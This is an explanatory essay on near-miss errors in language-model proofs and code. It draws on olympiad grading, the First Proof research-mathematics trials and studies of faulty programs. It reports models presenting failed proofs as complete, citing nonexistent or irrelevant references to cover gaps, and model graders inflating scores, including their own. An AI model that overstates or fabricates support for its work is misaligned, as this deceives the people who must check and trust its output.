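# Near-miss proofs and code: why fluent language-model output can land just off a narrow correctness target

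## Narrow targets and how a language model writes towards them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use language models to write mathematical proofs and software, where one small mistake can spoil an otherwise sound answer. Wrong answers can be hard to spot because they share the vocabulary and layout of right ones, and often most of the reasoning. It is an open question whether these near misses come from how developers train the models or will disappear as models improve.

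Suppose a function decides whether a year is a leap year using only the test `year % 4 == 0`, which checks whether the year divides evenly by 4. Under the Gregorian rule, as the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* explains, century years are leap years only if they divide evenly by 400, so 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The function is therefore right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 3 years in every 400. Although it gives the right answer for 99.25% of years, it does not meet its specification, which is the exact statement of what a program must do or a theorem must say.

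A correct leap-year test is `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, and most small edits break it. Changing the `or` to `and` makes the function find no leap years at all. Changing 400 to 40 gives correct results from 1801 to 2199 but wrongly counts 2200 as a leap year. Some edits, such as renaming the variable throughout, do no harm.

A program can also be wrong without doing much damage. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel has the same error as an older program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that dates would match between the two. The error only produces wrong weekdays for dates before 1 March 1900, whereas fixing it would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day.

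The mathematical example is an old classroom joke, a false proof by induction that all horses are the same colour. A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for *n* it also holds for *n* + 1. Here the claim is that the horses in any group of *n* share one colour, which is true for a group of one. In a group of *n* + 1 horses, the first *n* share a colour by assumption, and so do the last *n*. The horses in the middle belong to both sets, so the two colours must be the same, and all *n* + 1 horses match. This step is valid for every *n* from 2 upwards. It fails only when *n* is 1, because a group of two horses has none in the middle.

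### Near misses and far misses

Both examples are attempts at a *narrow target*, a task on which only a small set of answers counts as correct and most small changes to a correct answer make it wrong. A *near miss* is a wrong answer that a small local repair would make correct, while a *far miss* is a wrong answer whose approach must be replaced. The leap-year function is a near miss because adding one condition fixes it.

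The proof that all horses are the same color is a harder case. The gap in its text is tiny, but nobody can fill it, because that would take a proof that any two horses are the same color, which is false. As an attempt at the stated theorem, the proof is a far miss. But if the induction starts at two, the same lines correctly prove that if every pair of horses in a group matches, the whole group does. An answer's distance from a correct one therefore depends on the repair it needs, and its appearance is a poor guide to that.

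Unlike a proof or program, a 200-word summary usually gets only slightly better or worse when one word changes (though a lost "not" can do real harm), and common scoring methods give partial credit accordingly. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, put partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring on a single scale. Their measure slides a window of *N* tokens, or pieces of text, along an answer and counts the windows that differ from a reference answer. With *N* = 1, a single wrong token in a 500-token answer loses 1 point out of 500. When the window is as long as the answer, a single wrong token loses all the credit, which statisticians call 0-1 loss. Proofs and programs are near the all-or-nothing end, although they usually have many correct versions and the measure assumes one reference answer.

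In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers named AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports more than 49,000 respondents. The 66% figure measures how many developers are frustrated, not how often AI answers are wrong, and it predates the current models.

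### How a model writes an answer

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The *likelihood* of a text is the probability that the model assigns to the whole of it. For an answer *y* of *H* tokens to a prompt *x*, that is a product:

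p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

Suppose a model has written a function as far as `year % 4 == 0`, where the right and wrong versions are still identical. It now gives probability 0.6 to ending the line, which would be wrong, and 0.4 to continuing with `and` (the numbers are invented). *Temperature*, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. The model continues with `and` in 40% of samples at T = 1, 31% at T = 0.5, and 45% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and it writes the wrong function every time. The share for `and` stays below 50% at every temperature because temperature never changes which token ranks higher.

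The probabilities come first from *pretraining*. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, to lower the *cross-entropy loss* on a very large body of text. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one given 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

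Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, rewrite the loss as a reward and find that the reward is zero for every token except the true next one. The other tokens' probabilities fall only because all the probabilities must sum to one. On any given line, the loss therefore doesn't distinguish a substitute that would break the program from a harmless change of variable name. The model can still learn the difference over many texts, because people write the harmless alternatives more often than the broken ones.

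After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, and the optimiser raises the probability of those that score well, for instance by passing tests.

Scoring requires a *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so a suite that tested only 1996, 2023 and 2024 would accept the wrong leap-year function. A model grader is a language model that scores another model's answer. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It would reject the horse proof at the step from one horse to two.

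### What "smooth" means here

Likelihood is graded and changes smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas a finished, discrete text is either correct or not. This contrast relies heavily on the word "smooth", so it doesn't settle whether training on likelihood leaves a model badly suited to tasks where only correctness matters, even if the mismatch sounds almost self-evident.

The likelihood that a language model gives a fixed text changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and training depends on this because the optimiser works by following slopes. With its parameters fixed, the model can still give very different probabilities to texts that differ by a single token. There is no text halfway between `<` and `<=`, and a model can give one a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.0001.

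Smooth methods can also target correctness. The chance that a sampled answer is correct is the sum of the likelihoods of all the correct answers, and that sum also changes smoothly with the parameters. So if there is a structural problem, it must be that cross-entropy measures a different smooth quantity from the chance of a correct answer.

If a model reproduces the correct answers to a problem in the same proportions as its training text, but diverts half of its total probability to near misses, half of its samples are wrong. Its loss on a correct answer rises by only the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which is 0.0014 per token over a 500-token answer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a coverage metric, because a low loss requires the model to cover as much as possible of what the reference text contains. Leaving out something that people write can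 raise the loss without limit, while adding something wrong raises it only by taking probability away from the right answers.

Theoretical work also connects the two senses of smoothness for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A function's *sensitivity* on a string of bits is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output. The output of PARITY, which tests whether the number of ones is even, changes with every flip. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function occupies an isolated point in parameter space. A small change to its parameters substantially changes its predictions on long inputs, which makes such a point hard for training to find.

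Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a transformer with random starting parameters almost surely computes a function that has many low-sensitivity strings. The parameter settings for functions with no zero-sensitivity strings, such as PARITY, have zero volume, and the paper calls these functions provably unlearnable. The researchers could reliably train transformers on MAJORITY, which is true when a string has more ones than zeros.

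PARITY is sensitive everywhere, whereas validity is sensitive only close to valid texts. One wrong symbol flips the verdict on a proof, but most strings of symbols are nonsense and stay nonsense when one symbol changes. In this respect validity looks more like MAJORITY, which is sensitive only where ones and zeros nearly balance. This result therefore doesn't prove that transformers cannot learn narrow targets.

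The theorems also concern a transformer of fixed size that answers in a single pass, as its inputs get ever longer. Hahn and Rofin find that the effect disappears once the model has a scratchpad, where it can write out intermediate steps. A function that is "unlearnable" in the theoretical sense may still be learnable in practice. The result of Kövér and colleagues also rules out FIRST, the function that returns the first bit, for long enough inputs, yet transformers learn FIRST well in practice.

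### Two positions

One view is that near misses result from the training objective itself. Training on likelihood spreads probability over whatever looks plausible, including near misses, so a better model of the same kind will keep producing them unless something other than likelihood corrects it.

Kalai and colleagues offer a theorem that supports part of this. They divide plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E, and they turn the model into a classifier that labels a text valid when its likelihood exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then test this classifier on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors. If err_iiv is the share it gets wrong, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

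err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, and the paper argues that cross-entropy training keeps it small. The ratio |V|/|E| is also usually small on a narrow target, because wrong variants far outnumber right ones. A model whose likelihoods poorly separate valid from invalid texts must therefore generate errors, even if its training data contained none.

The result then depends on err_iiv, which is large for arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays, because they have no pattern to learn. It can be small for spelling, which follows rules, and in principle for proofs and programs too, since they also follow rules. The paper also notes that a perfect fit to error-free data would produce no errors, and that errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining.

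Trauger and Tewari prove that even when a model has exactly the right next-token probabilities, no fast decoding method finds the most probable whole text for every distribution. That text is the best output under 0-1 loss. But the hard case in their proof gives every token equal probability, which is very unlike a trained model's predictions halfway through a line of code, so the result seems a weak reason to expect near misses in particular.

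The other position is that near misses come from a temporary shortage of skill, training or checking. Letter counting gives this view a little support. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. R1 still works in tokens, but by writing out the steps it got past a limitation that had seemed built into them.

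Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *The Coverage Principle*. They agree that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of success, and in one experiment the two moved in opposite directions. They argue that success depends on *coverage*, which is whether the model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. They measure it by the share of answers from the training distribution that are at least *N* times less likely under the model than under that distribution. When that share is small, roughly *N* samples will usually include a good answer. They prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and without the same penalty for length. On a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall divergence from the data grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage at the end of training did not depend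 on length.

The proof assumes that the training data include correct answers to that kind of task, which is far from obvious for a theorem that nobody has yet proved. Someone or something must also pick out the correct sample. If only a verifier can do that, the shortage may be over only for tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably.

Headline scores do little to show which of the two positions is right. The first expert-graded results on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad were very low, which is consistent with both. Later gains are ambiguous too, because current systems combine likelihood training with reinforcement learning on checked answers, and someone who blames likelihood training for near misses would also expect the reinforcement learning to help. A cleaner test would track only base models and measure whether the share of near misses among their answers to narrow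 targets keeps falling as their cross-entropy loss falls, or levels off.

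## What expert graders find in model-written proofs

Marks for individual problems and graders' comments can often separate near misses from far misses, which a total score lumps together. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) reports both for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high-school competition with six problems over two days, each requiring a full proof. The researchers tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, too soon for solutions to have entered the training data.

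### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Eleven models attempted each problem four times, producing 264 solutions. The models were told that human judges would grade their answers and were asked to show every step of the proof. Each of the four judges had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges independently graded each solution out of 7, using a marking scheme prepared in advance that gave partial credit for significant progress. The solutions were fully anonymous except for those from five models added to the test later.

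The table gives each model's average over its four attempts, with the two easiest problems, 1 and 4, ahead of the others.

| Model | Total (of 42) | P1 | P4 | P2 | P3 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
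| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The highest total was 12.6, or 30% of the maximum, from a model released after the problems were public. Among the models released before then, only Gemini-2.5-Pro earned more than a trivial score, at about 25%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%.

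Petrov and colleagues did not count near misses, but their marks limit how many there could have been. No model averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7 on Problem 2, 3, 5 or 6. A model's four attempts at any one of these problems therefore earned fewer than 3 points in total, so none of the 176 attempts at them can have earned 3 points. A proof that needed only a small repair would normally earn much more than that under a scheme that rewards partial progress.

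Problem 4 shows a similar pattern. Nine of the 44 attempts were correct, and the other 35 earned only a handful of points between them. Even on Problem 1, the easiest for the models, Grok 3's average of 2.0 comes from one perfect solution and three others that earned about one point in total.

Real near misses were also most likely on Problem 1. The task is to prove that, for any positive integers *k* and *d*, every digit of *n*^*k* in base 2*n* is greater than *d* once the odd number *n* is large enough. For example, with *n* = 11 and *k* = 3, 1331 in base 22 has the digits 2, 16 and 11. The usual proof numbers the digits from the right, starting at 0, and shows that digit *i* is at least *n*/2^*i*, rounded down. In the example, these lower bounds are 11, 5 and 2, from right to left.

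The bound weakens with each digit to the left, so the proof must also show that the number of digits is limited. Because *n*^*k* is smaller than (2*n*)^*k*, it has at most *k* digits in base 2*n*. The judges awarded one of the seven points, for the end of the argument, only to solutions that proved this. A solution that lacked only this step would score 6, and adding one line would fix it. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini averaged 6.5 and 6.3, each losing only two or three points in total over four attempts.

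### What went wrong first

For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first step that was wrong or badly explained and sorted these steps into four classes. Logic errors were the most common. On Problem 2, about a polynomial's coefficients, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one coefficient and then used it for all of them. Several models, especially o3-mini, called essential steps "trivial" instead of proving them.

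An error of assumption is the use of an unproven or false claim in a proof. In Problem 4, a geometry problem, o3-mini's proof relied on the unstated assumption that a point C lies outside a circle. This contradicts the theorem to be proved, that C is the midpoint of a chord of that circle, because the midpoint of a chord always lies inside the circle.

The judges used the label "creativity" for solutions that took the wrong strategy from the start, so these are far misses by definition. In Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models tried to prove that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. A model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

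Errors of algebra or arithmetic were rarer, and they sound like the best candidates for near misses. Problem 5 asks for which *k* the sum of the *k*-th powers of the binomial coefficients of *n* is divisible by *n* + 1 for every *n*. The answer is all even *k*. The original DeepSeek-R1 tried *k* = 4 and *n* = 7, got a sum of 1,894,391, and ruled out 4 because 8 does not divide that number. The true sum is 3,395,016, which 8 does divide. (The wrong sum is odd, which is impossible here, since the eight coefficients come in four equal pairs.)

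Correcting the sum would have fixed the case *k* = 4, but R1 would still not have proved the result for every even *k* and every *n*. The first error in a solution is therefore a poor measure of how close the solution is to a correct one, because the argument may fail even after that error is corrected.

On the same problem, QwQ correctly found that the solutions are all the even numbers, but it gave only 2 as its boxed answer. Its stated reasoning was that the problem required a boxed answer and that the smallest solution was probably the expected one. Petrov and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that bases its reward on a boxed final answer, which they say trains models to treat every problem as if it had one. If they are right, this error did not come from training on likelihood.

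Just deleting the box would have corrected the answer. But QwQ averaged 0.0 on Problem 5, so the judges gave no credit for the argument before the box either. Models also tended to check a pattern in small cases and then assert that it holds in general, which often works when only the final number counts.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models presented nearly every attempt as a complete solution. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 on Problem 2. Gemini-2.5-Pro often filled gaps in its proofs by citing works that do not exist, mostly on problems it could not solve.

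All four of Gemini's attempts on Problem 6 contained references that the judges could not trace. In the problem, *n* people share cupcakes arranged in a circle, and each person can divide the circle into *n* runs of neighbouring cupcakes that are all worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets at least 1. Gemini cited a "Fair Partition Lemma" from a paper with an emoji in its title. The lemma is the same claim without the condition that the cupcakes in each run are neighbours. Without that condition, the claim can be false when there are three or more people, so a real reference could not have fixed the proof.

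Some automatic graders scored these proofs much higher than human judges did. Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade the solutions, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct grading. On average, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, about 22 times the 0.9 that the judges had given. It gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, which had earned 1.2 from the judges, and only 18.4 to the model that the judges had placed first. Of the three graders, o4-mini came closest to the judges' scores, but it still gave o1-pro 12.8 points instead of 1.2 and favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

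### Later olympiads

Petrov and colleagues point to a concurrent study with a similar result, *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) by Mahdavi and colleagues. It tested somewhat older models on problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which are about as hard as USAMO problems. Its graders labelled each solution correct or incorrect, so the labels don't show how close the incorrect solutions came to being correct. The problems were also old enough that the models might have seen them in training.

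Scores have since risen. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the IMO with 35 points out of 42, equivalent to five perfect solutions out of six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. GPT-5.4 reportedly scored about 95% on the 2026 USAMO, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 claims full marks on the 2026 IMO. Scores this high leave few failed olympiad proofs to examine, so research mathematics now provides better evidence about errors.

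### First Proof's second batch

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Before a trial in February 2026, the organisers tried the problems on GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs held up, according to The Sociable. OpenAI later entered an unreleased model, and OpenAI's chief scientist thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those six.

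*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. The organisers chose ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and ran all the systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers had first tried the problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. The failure rates therefore apply to problems that strong models had already failed to solve quickly, not to research mathematics in general.

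One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, entered by OpenAI. The other three were harnesses, code that calls a language model repeatedly to draft, check and revise an answer. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A technical fault kept ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, which left 39 solutions.

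Thirty experts refereed the solutions much as they would a journal submission, without knowing which system had written them. Two or three experts read each solution, and the organisers turned their reports into one of four decisions. The totals by system are as follows.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
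| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The organisers counted the two best ratings as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's results may understate its ability, since its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted its runs.

The grade "minor revisions" covers both near misses and correct proofs that are poorly written or cited. The organisers told referees to choose it over "major revisions" if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without a second review. They also ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof could not fall below "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were very poor. Most of the twelve solutions in this group were mathematically sound but did not credit earlier work or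 were unclear. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's total at "six or seven" because some answers were borderline passes.

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 2 is one of the few in the group with a mathematical slip. The problem is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, strips of paper joined at the ends after a half twist. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The variant divides the strip into triangles and allows each to be distorted in certain ways. A solution has to show that no length-to-width ratio below √3 works and that ratios arbitrarily close to √3 do.

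ChatGPT's proof of the lower bound closely followed Schwartz's published argument without acknowledging it. For the other half, ChatGPT cited Michael Sadowsky for a smooth band, but Sadowsky's band is not fully smooth, because its slope varies continuously but its curvature may jump. Halpern and Weaver constructed the first fully smooth one in 1977. The referees saw that a corrected reference would fix this near miss, and they did not lower the rating.

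Only three solutions were graded between a pass and a rejection. One was ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10, about a von Neumann algebra (an algebra of operators on an infinite-dimensional space) built from smaller ones according to a graph. The task was to prove that the combined algebra has a property called proper proximality. A version of the argument already existed for groups, and the difficulty was adapting it to algebras, where steps that are easy for groups can fail.

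The referees found ChatGPT's overall strategy coherent, but two central lemmas had no valid proof. For the main technical result, ChatGPT cited a paper without indicating how to apply it. One referee confirmed that the approach works but said completing it is far from routine, and rated the solution between major revisions and rejection. ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem also had the right plan and received the same rating. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair it, which is too much work to count as a "small local repair".

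### Missing steps behind a citation

Of the 19 rejected solutions, two were attempts to prove the opposite of the true answer, and one relied on an invented definition. At least five included an explicit statement that they were incomplete, which almost never appeared in solutions from 2025 models.

At least six others read as complete proofs, but their hardest step depended on a published result that did not exist, did not apply or did not prove enough. All four of ChatGPT's rejected solutions had this fault. OpenAI had prompted the model to give "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement and not to return until it had a complete proof. That prompt may have encouraged the fault, though ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness each produced an example too.

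On Problem 4, ChatGPT stated a theorem that was essentially the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement. On Problem 3, about the chance that a random weighted sum reaches a given value, ChatGPT relied on two lemmas that the cited sources do not contain. Even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would settle a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open, so proving that lemma would have required new mathematics.

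The smallest visible error was in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5. The problem concerns a heat equation with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is zero. It asks whether the equation has at most one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution over states that doesn't change as the system evolves. ChatGPT cited a known result as if it held for every starting state, but it holds only for *almost* every one.

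A system that has two states, 1 and 2, and never moves between them shows why the difference matters. Its invariant measures include one that puts all the probability on state 1 and another that puts it all on state 2. Under the first measure, state 2 has probability zero, so a claim can hold "almost everywhere" and still be false at state 2. The problem was to show that no second invariant measure exists, but such a measure can put all its probability on the exceptions that "almost everywhere" allows.

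All three referees recommended rejection, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to find the error. Changing one word would have made ChatGPT's citation true, but its proof would still have lacked a lemma. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that ProofCouncil supplied what a correct answer needed at this point, a new estimate of how strongly the extra push can affect the system. A standard argument then finishes the proof. The referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and were impressed by its novelty.

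In many reports, referees complained that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. An otherwise correct proof from the UCLA harness included an explanation that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 covered easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important but irrelevant works.

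This habit is weak evidence that training on likelihood produces near misses. Mathematicians normally write "by standard arguments" where such arguments exist, and a model can learn where the phrase usually appears without being able to supply the argument. The evidence is weak because these systems were not trained on likelihood alone, and because students who run out of ideas write the same phrase.

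No system solved Problems 4, 8 or 10. All four systems failed completely on Problem 4, and the three "major revisions" were for Problems 8 and 10. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, described a similar split. In some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, and in others they had the right structure but did not complete all the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but were not necessarily harder.

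### The third batch

First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven. At least one system solved each problem correctly. According to the announcement, each of the two systems solved two more problems than in June. That implies seven for ProofCouncil in June, when it had six passing solutions plus the missing answer to Problem 6. Each batch had ten problems, and the problems were different each time, so a gain of two could partly be luck.

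The grading had also changed. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer received the same label as a slightly wrong one. Wrong answers could now receive negative marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale for correctness as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and 0 for no answer. If a hopeless proof loses as many marks as a perfect one gains, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong.

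Siege, an Anthropic system that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five answers, three of them correct. MerLean, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, solved four problems, fewer than Astra solved alone. Humanize, built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. The referees judged Humanize generally weaker than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so the rapid progress since then does not extend to every current system.

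Citations had improved but were still weak. The referees found them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had a negative average score for exposition, though nine were correct. By October, the best system's proofs were more often badly written than wrong, whereas the solutions of early 2025 had been fluent but worthless.

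Poor exposition slows checking, which was already difficult. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Checking the 39 solutions had taken thirty experts two days of joint work.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. thezvi (2026) recounts in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model wrote them after working on about 4,000 problems. Three were soon withdrawn, leaving 719, and none of the three had a machine-checked proof. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some papers also needed corrections. The withdrawal rate is about 0.4%, but it reflects only errors that had already been found and were serious enough for withdrawal.

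A favourable expert review does not always mean that someone has checked every line. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) collects reviews of earlier proofs by OpenAI's models. Some reviewers worked through individual lemmas and constants, while others concentrated on overall structure, writing or use of the literature. A reviewer who reads only for structure could easily miss an "everywhere" that should be "almost everywhere".

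## Where model-written code goes wrong and what tests miss

Programs are much quicker to check than proofs because a computer can run one on hundreds of inputs in seconds. Researchers have therefore been able to collect thousands of wrong programs and sort them by cause. The resulting counts are more informative about near misses than olympiad marks, but they are only as reliable as the tests used to identify the wrong programs.

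### Five kinds of mistake

Suppose a shop records its takings for each day, with −1 for any day when it did not open. The task is to find the largest total over *k* consecutive open days, or 0 if there is no such run. This Python function does it correctly:

```python
def best_run(takings, k):
    best = 0
    for i in range(len(takings) - k + 1):
        run = takings[i:i + k]
        if all(t >= 0 for t in run):
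            best = max(best, sum(run))
    return best
```

The table shows five ways to get it wrong.

| Mistake | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one bound | `range(len(takings) - k)` | The loop never reaches the last run |
| Missing corner case | `return max(totals)`, where `totals` lists the total of every open run | The program crashes if there is no open run |
| Wrong condition | `if any(t >= 0 for t in run)` | Runs that include closed days count too |
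| Misread requirement | `return sum(sorted(takings)[-k:])` | The program adds up the *k* best days, consecutive or not |
| Wrong algorithm | `i = takings.index(max(takings))`, then extend the run towards the better neighbour | The program assumes that the best run contains the best day |

Adding `+ 1` repairs the bound, adding `default=0` repairs the corner case, and changing `any` to `all` repairs the condition, so those three programs are near misses. The program with the misread requirement and the one with the wrong algorithm are far misses, because neither examines every run of consecutive days and someone would have to write that part from scratch. With takings of 9, 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 and *k* = 3, the wrong algorithm starts from the 9 and returns 9, although the last three days total 15.

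Corner cases, or edge cases, are inputs at or near the limits of what a problem allows. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) gives empty strings, arrays of size 1 and maximum integer values as examples.

Models can misread even the basic requirements of a problem. One contest problem asks for an ordering of the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 that meets a certain condition. An ordering uses each number exactly once, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that fills the answer with alternating 1s and 2s.

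An algorithm can also be wrong because it is too slow. In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a problem about choosing numbers with the largest product and raised the limit from 13 numbers to 200. Some models still wrote `for subset in combinations(nums, k)`, which tries every possible choice. With 13 numbers there are at most 1,716 subsets of any one size, but there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 numbers from 200. The loop is logically correct but would never finish. A method that builds up the answer in a table needs about 20,000 steps.

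### Do off-by-one errors dominate?

Many programmers would expect off-by-one errors to be the most common kind, and *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) seems to support that. The study sorted 86,726 failing programs that seven models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. Among the programs that crashed while running, the most common error in every language except Rust was reading or writing outside the bounds of an array or similar structure. With the standard prompt, this error accounted for 60% of these crashes in C++, 51% in C, 46% in Java and 28% in Rust.

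However, the study covers only programs that crashed or failed to compile. With compilation errors included, out-of-bounds access falls to about 13% of the total. Out-of-bounds access is also a much broader class than off-by-one errors. The paper's Java example reads `dp[i - 2]` when `i` is 1, which is a missing corner case. The language model that labeled the errors tended to put "out of bounds" for any segmentation fault, a type of crash that reveals little about its cause.

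The study also misses many off-by-one errors. A loop that stops one iteration too early usually stays within bounds and returns the wrong answer, so these figures would not include it.

Debugging by hand avoids both problems. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, asked DeepSeek-R1 for C++ solutions to 80 problems from 2024 regional contests, leaving out the hardest. Only five solutions passed every test. Two strong student programmers then examined the 75 failures. When a program seemed to have several faults, they corrected it until it passed, then put the suspected faults back step by step to see which caused the failure.

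Incorrect algorithms made up 12.4% of the errors identified, and misread requirements 10.6%. Missed edge cases and faulty conditions each made up 8.7%. Subtracting the missed edge cases from the boundary errors leaves about 6.8% for off-by-one errors. Another 36.7% of the errors were specific to one type of algorithm, such as a misused formula or a greedy choice that doesn't lead to the best overall result.

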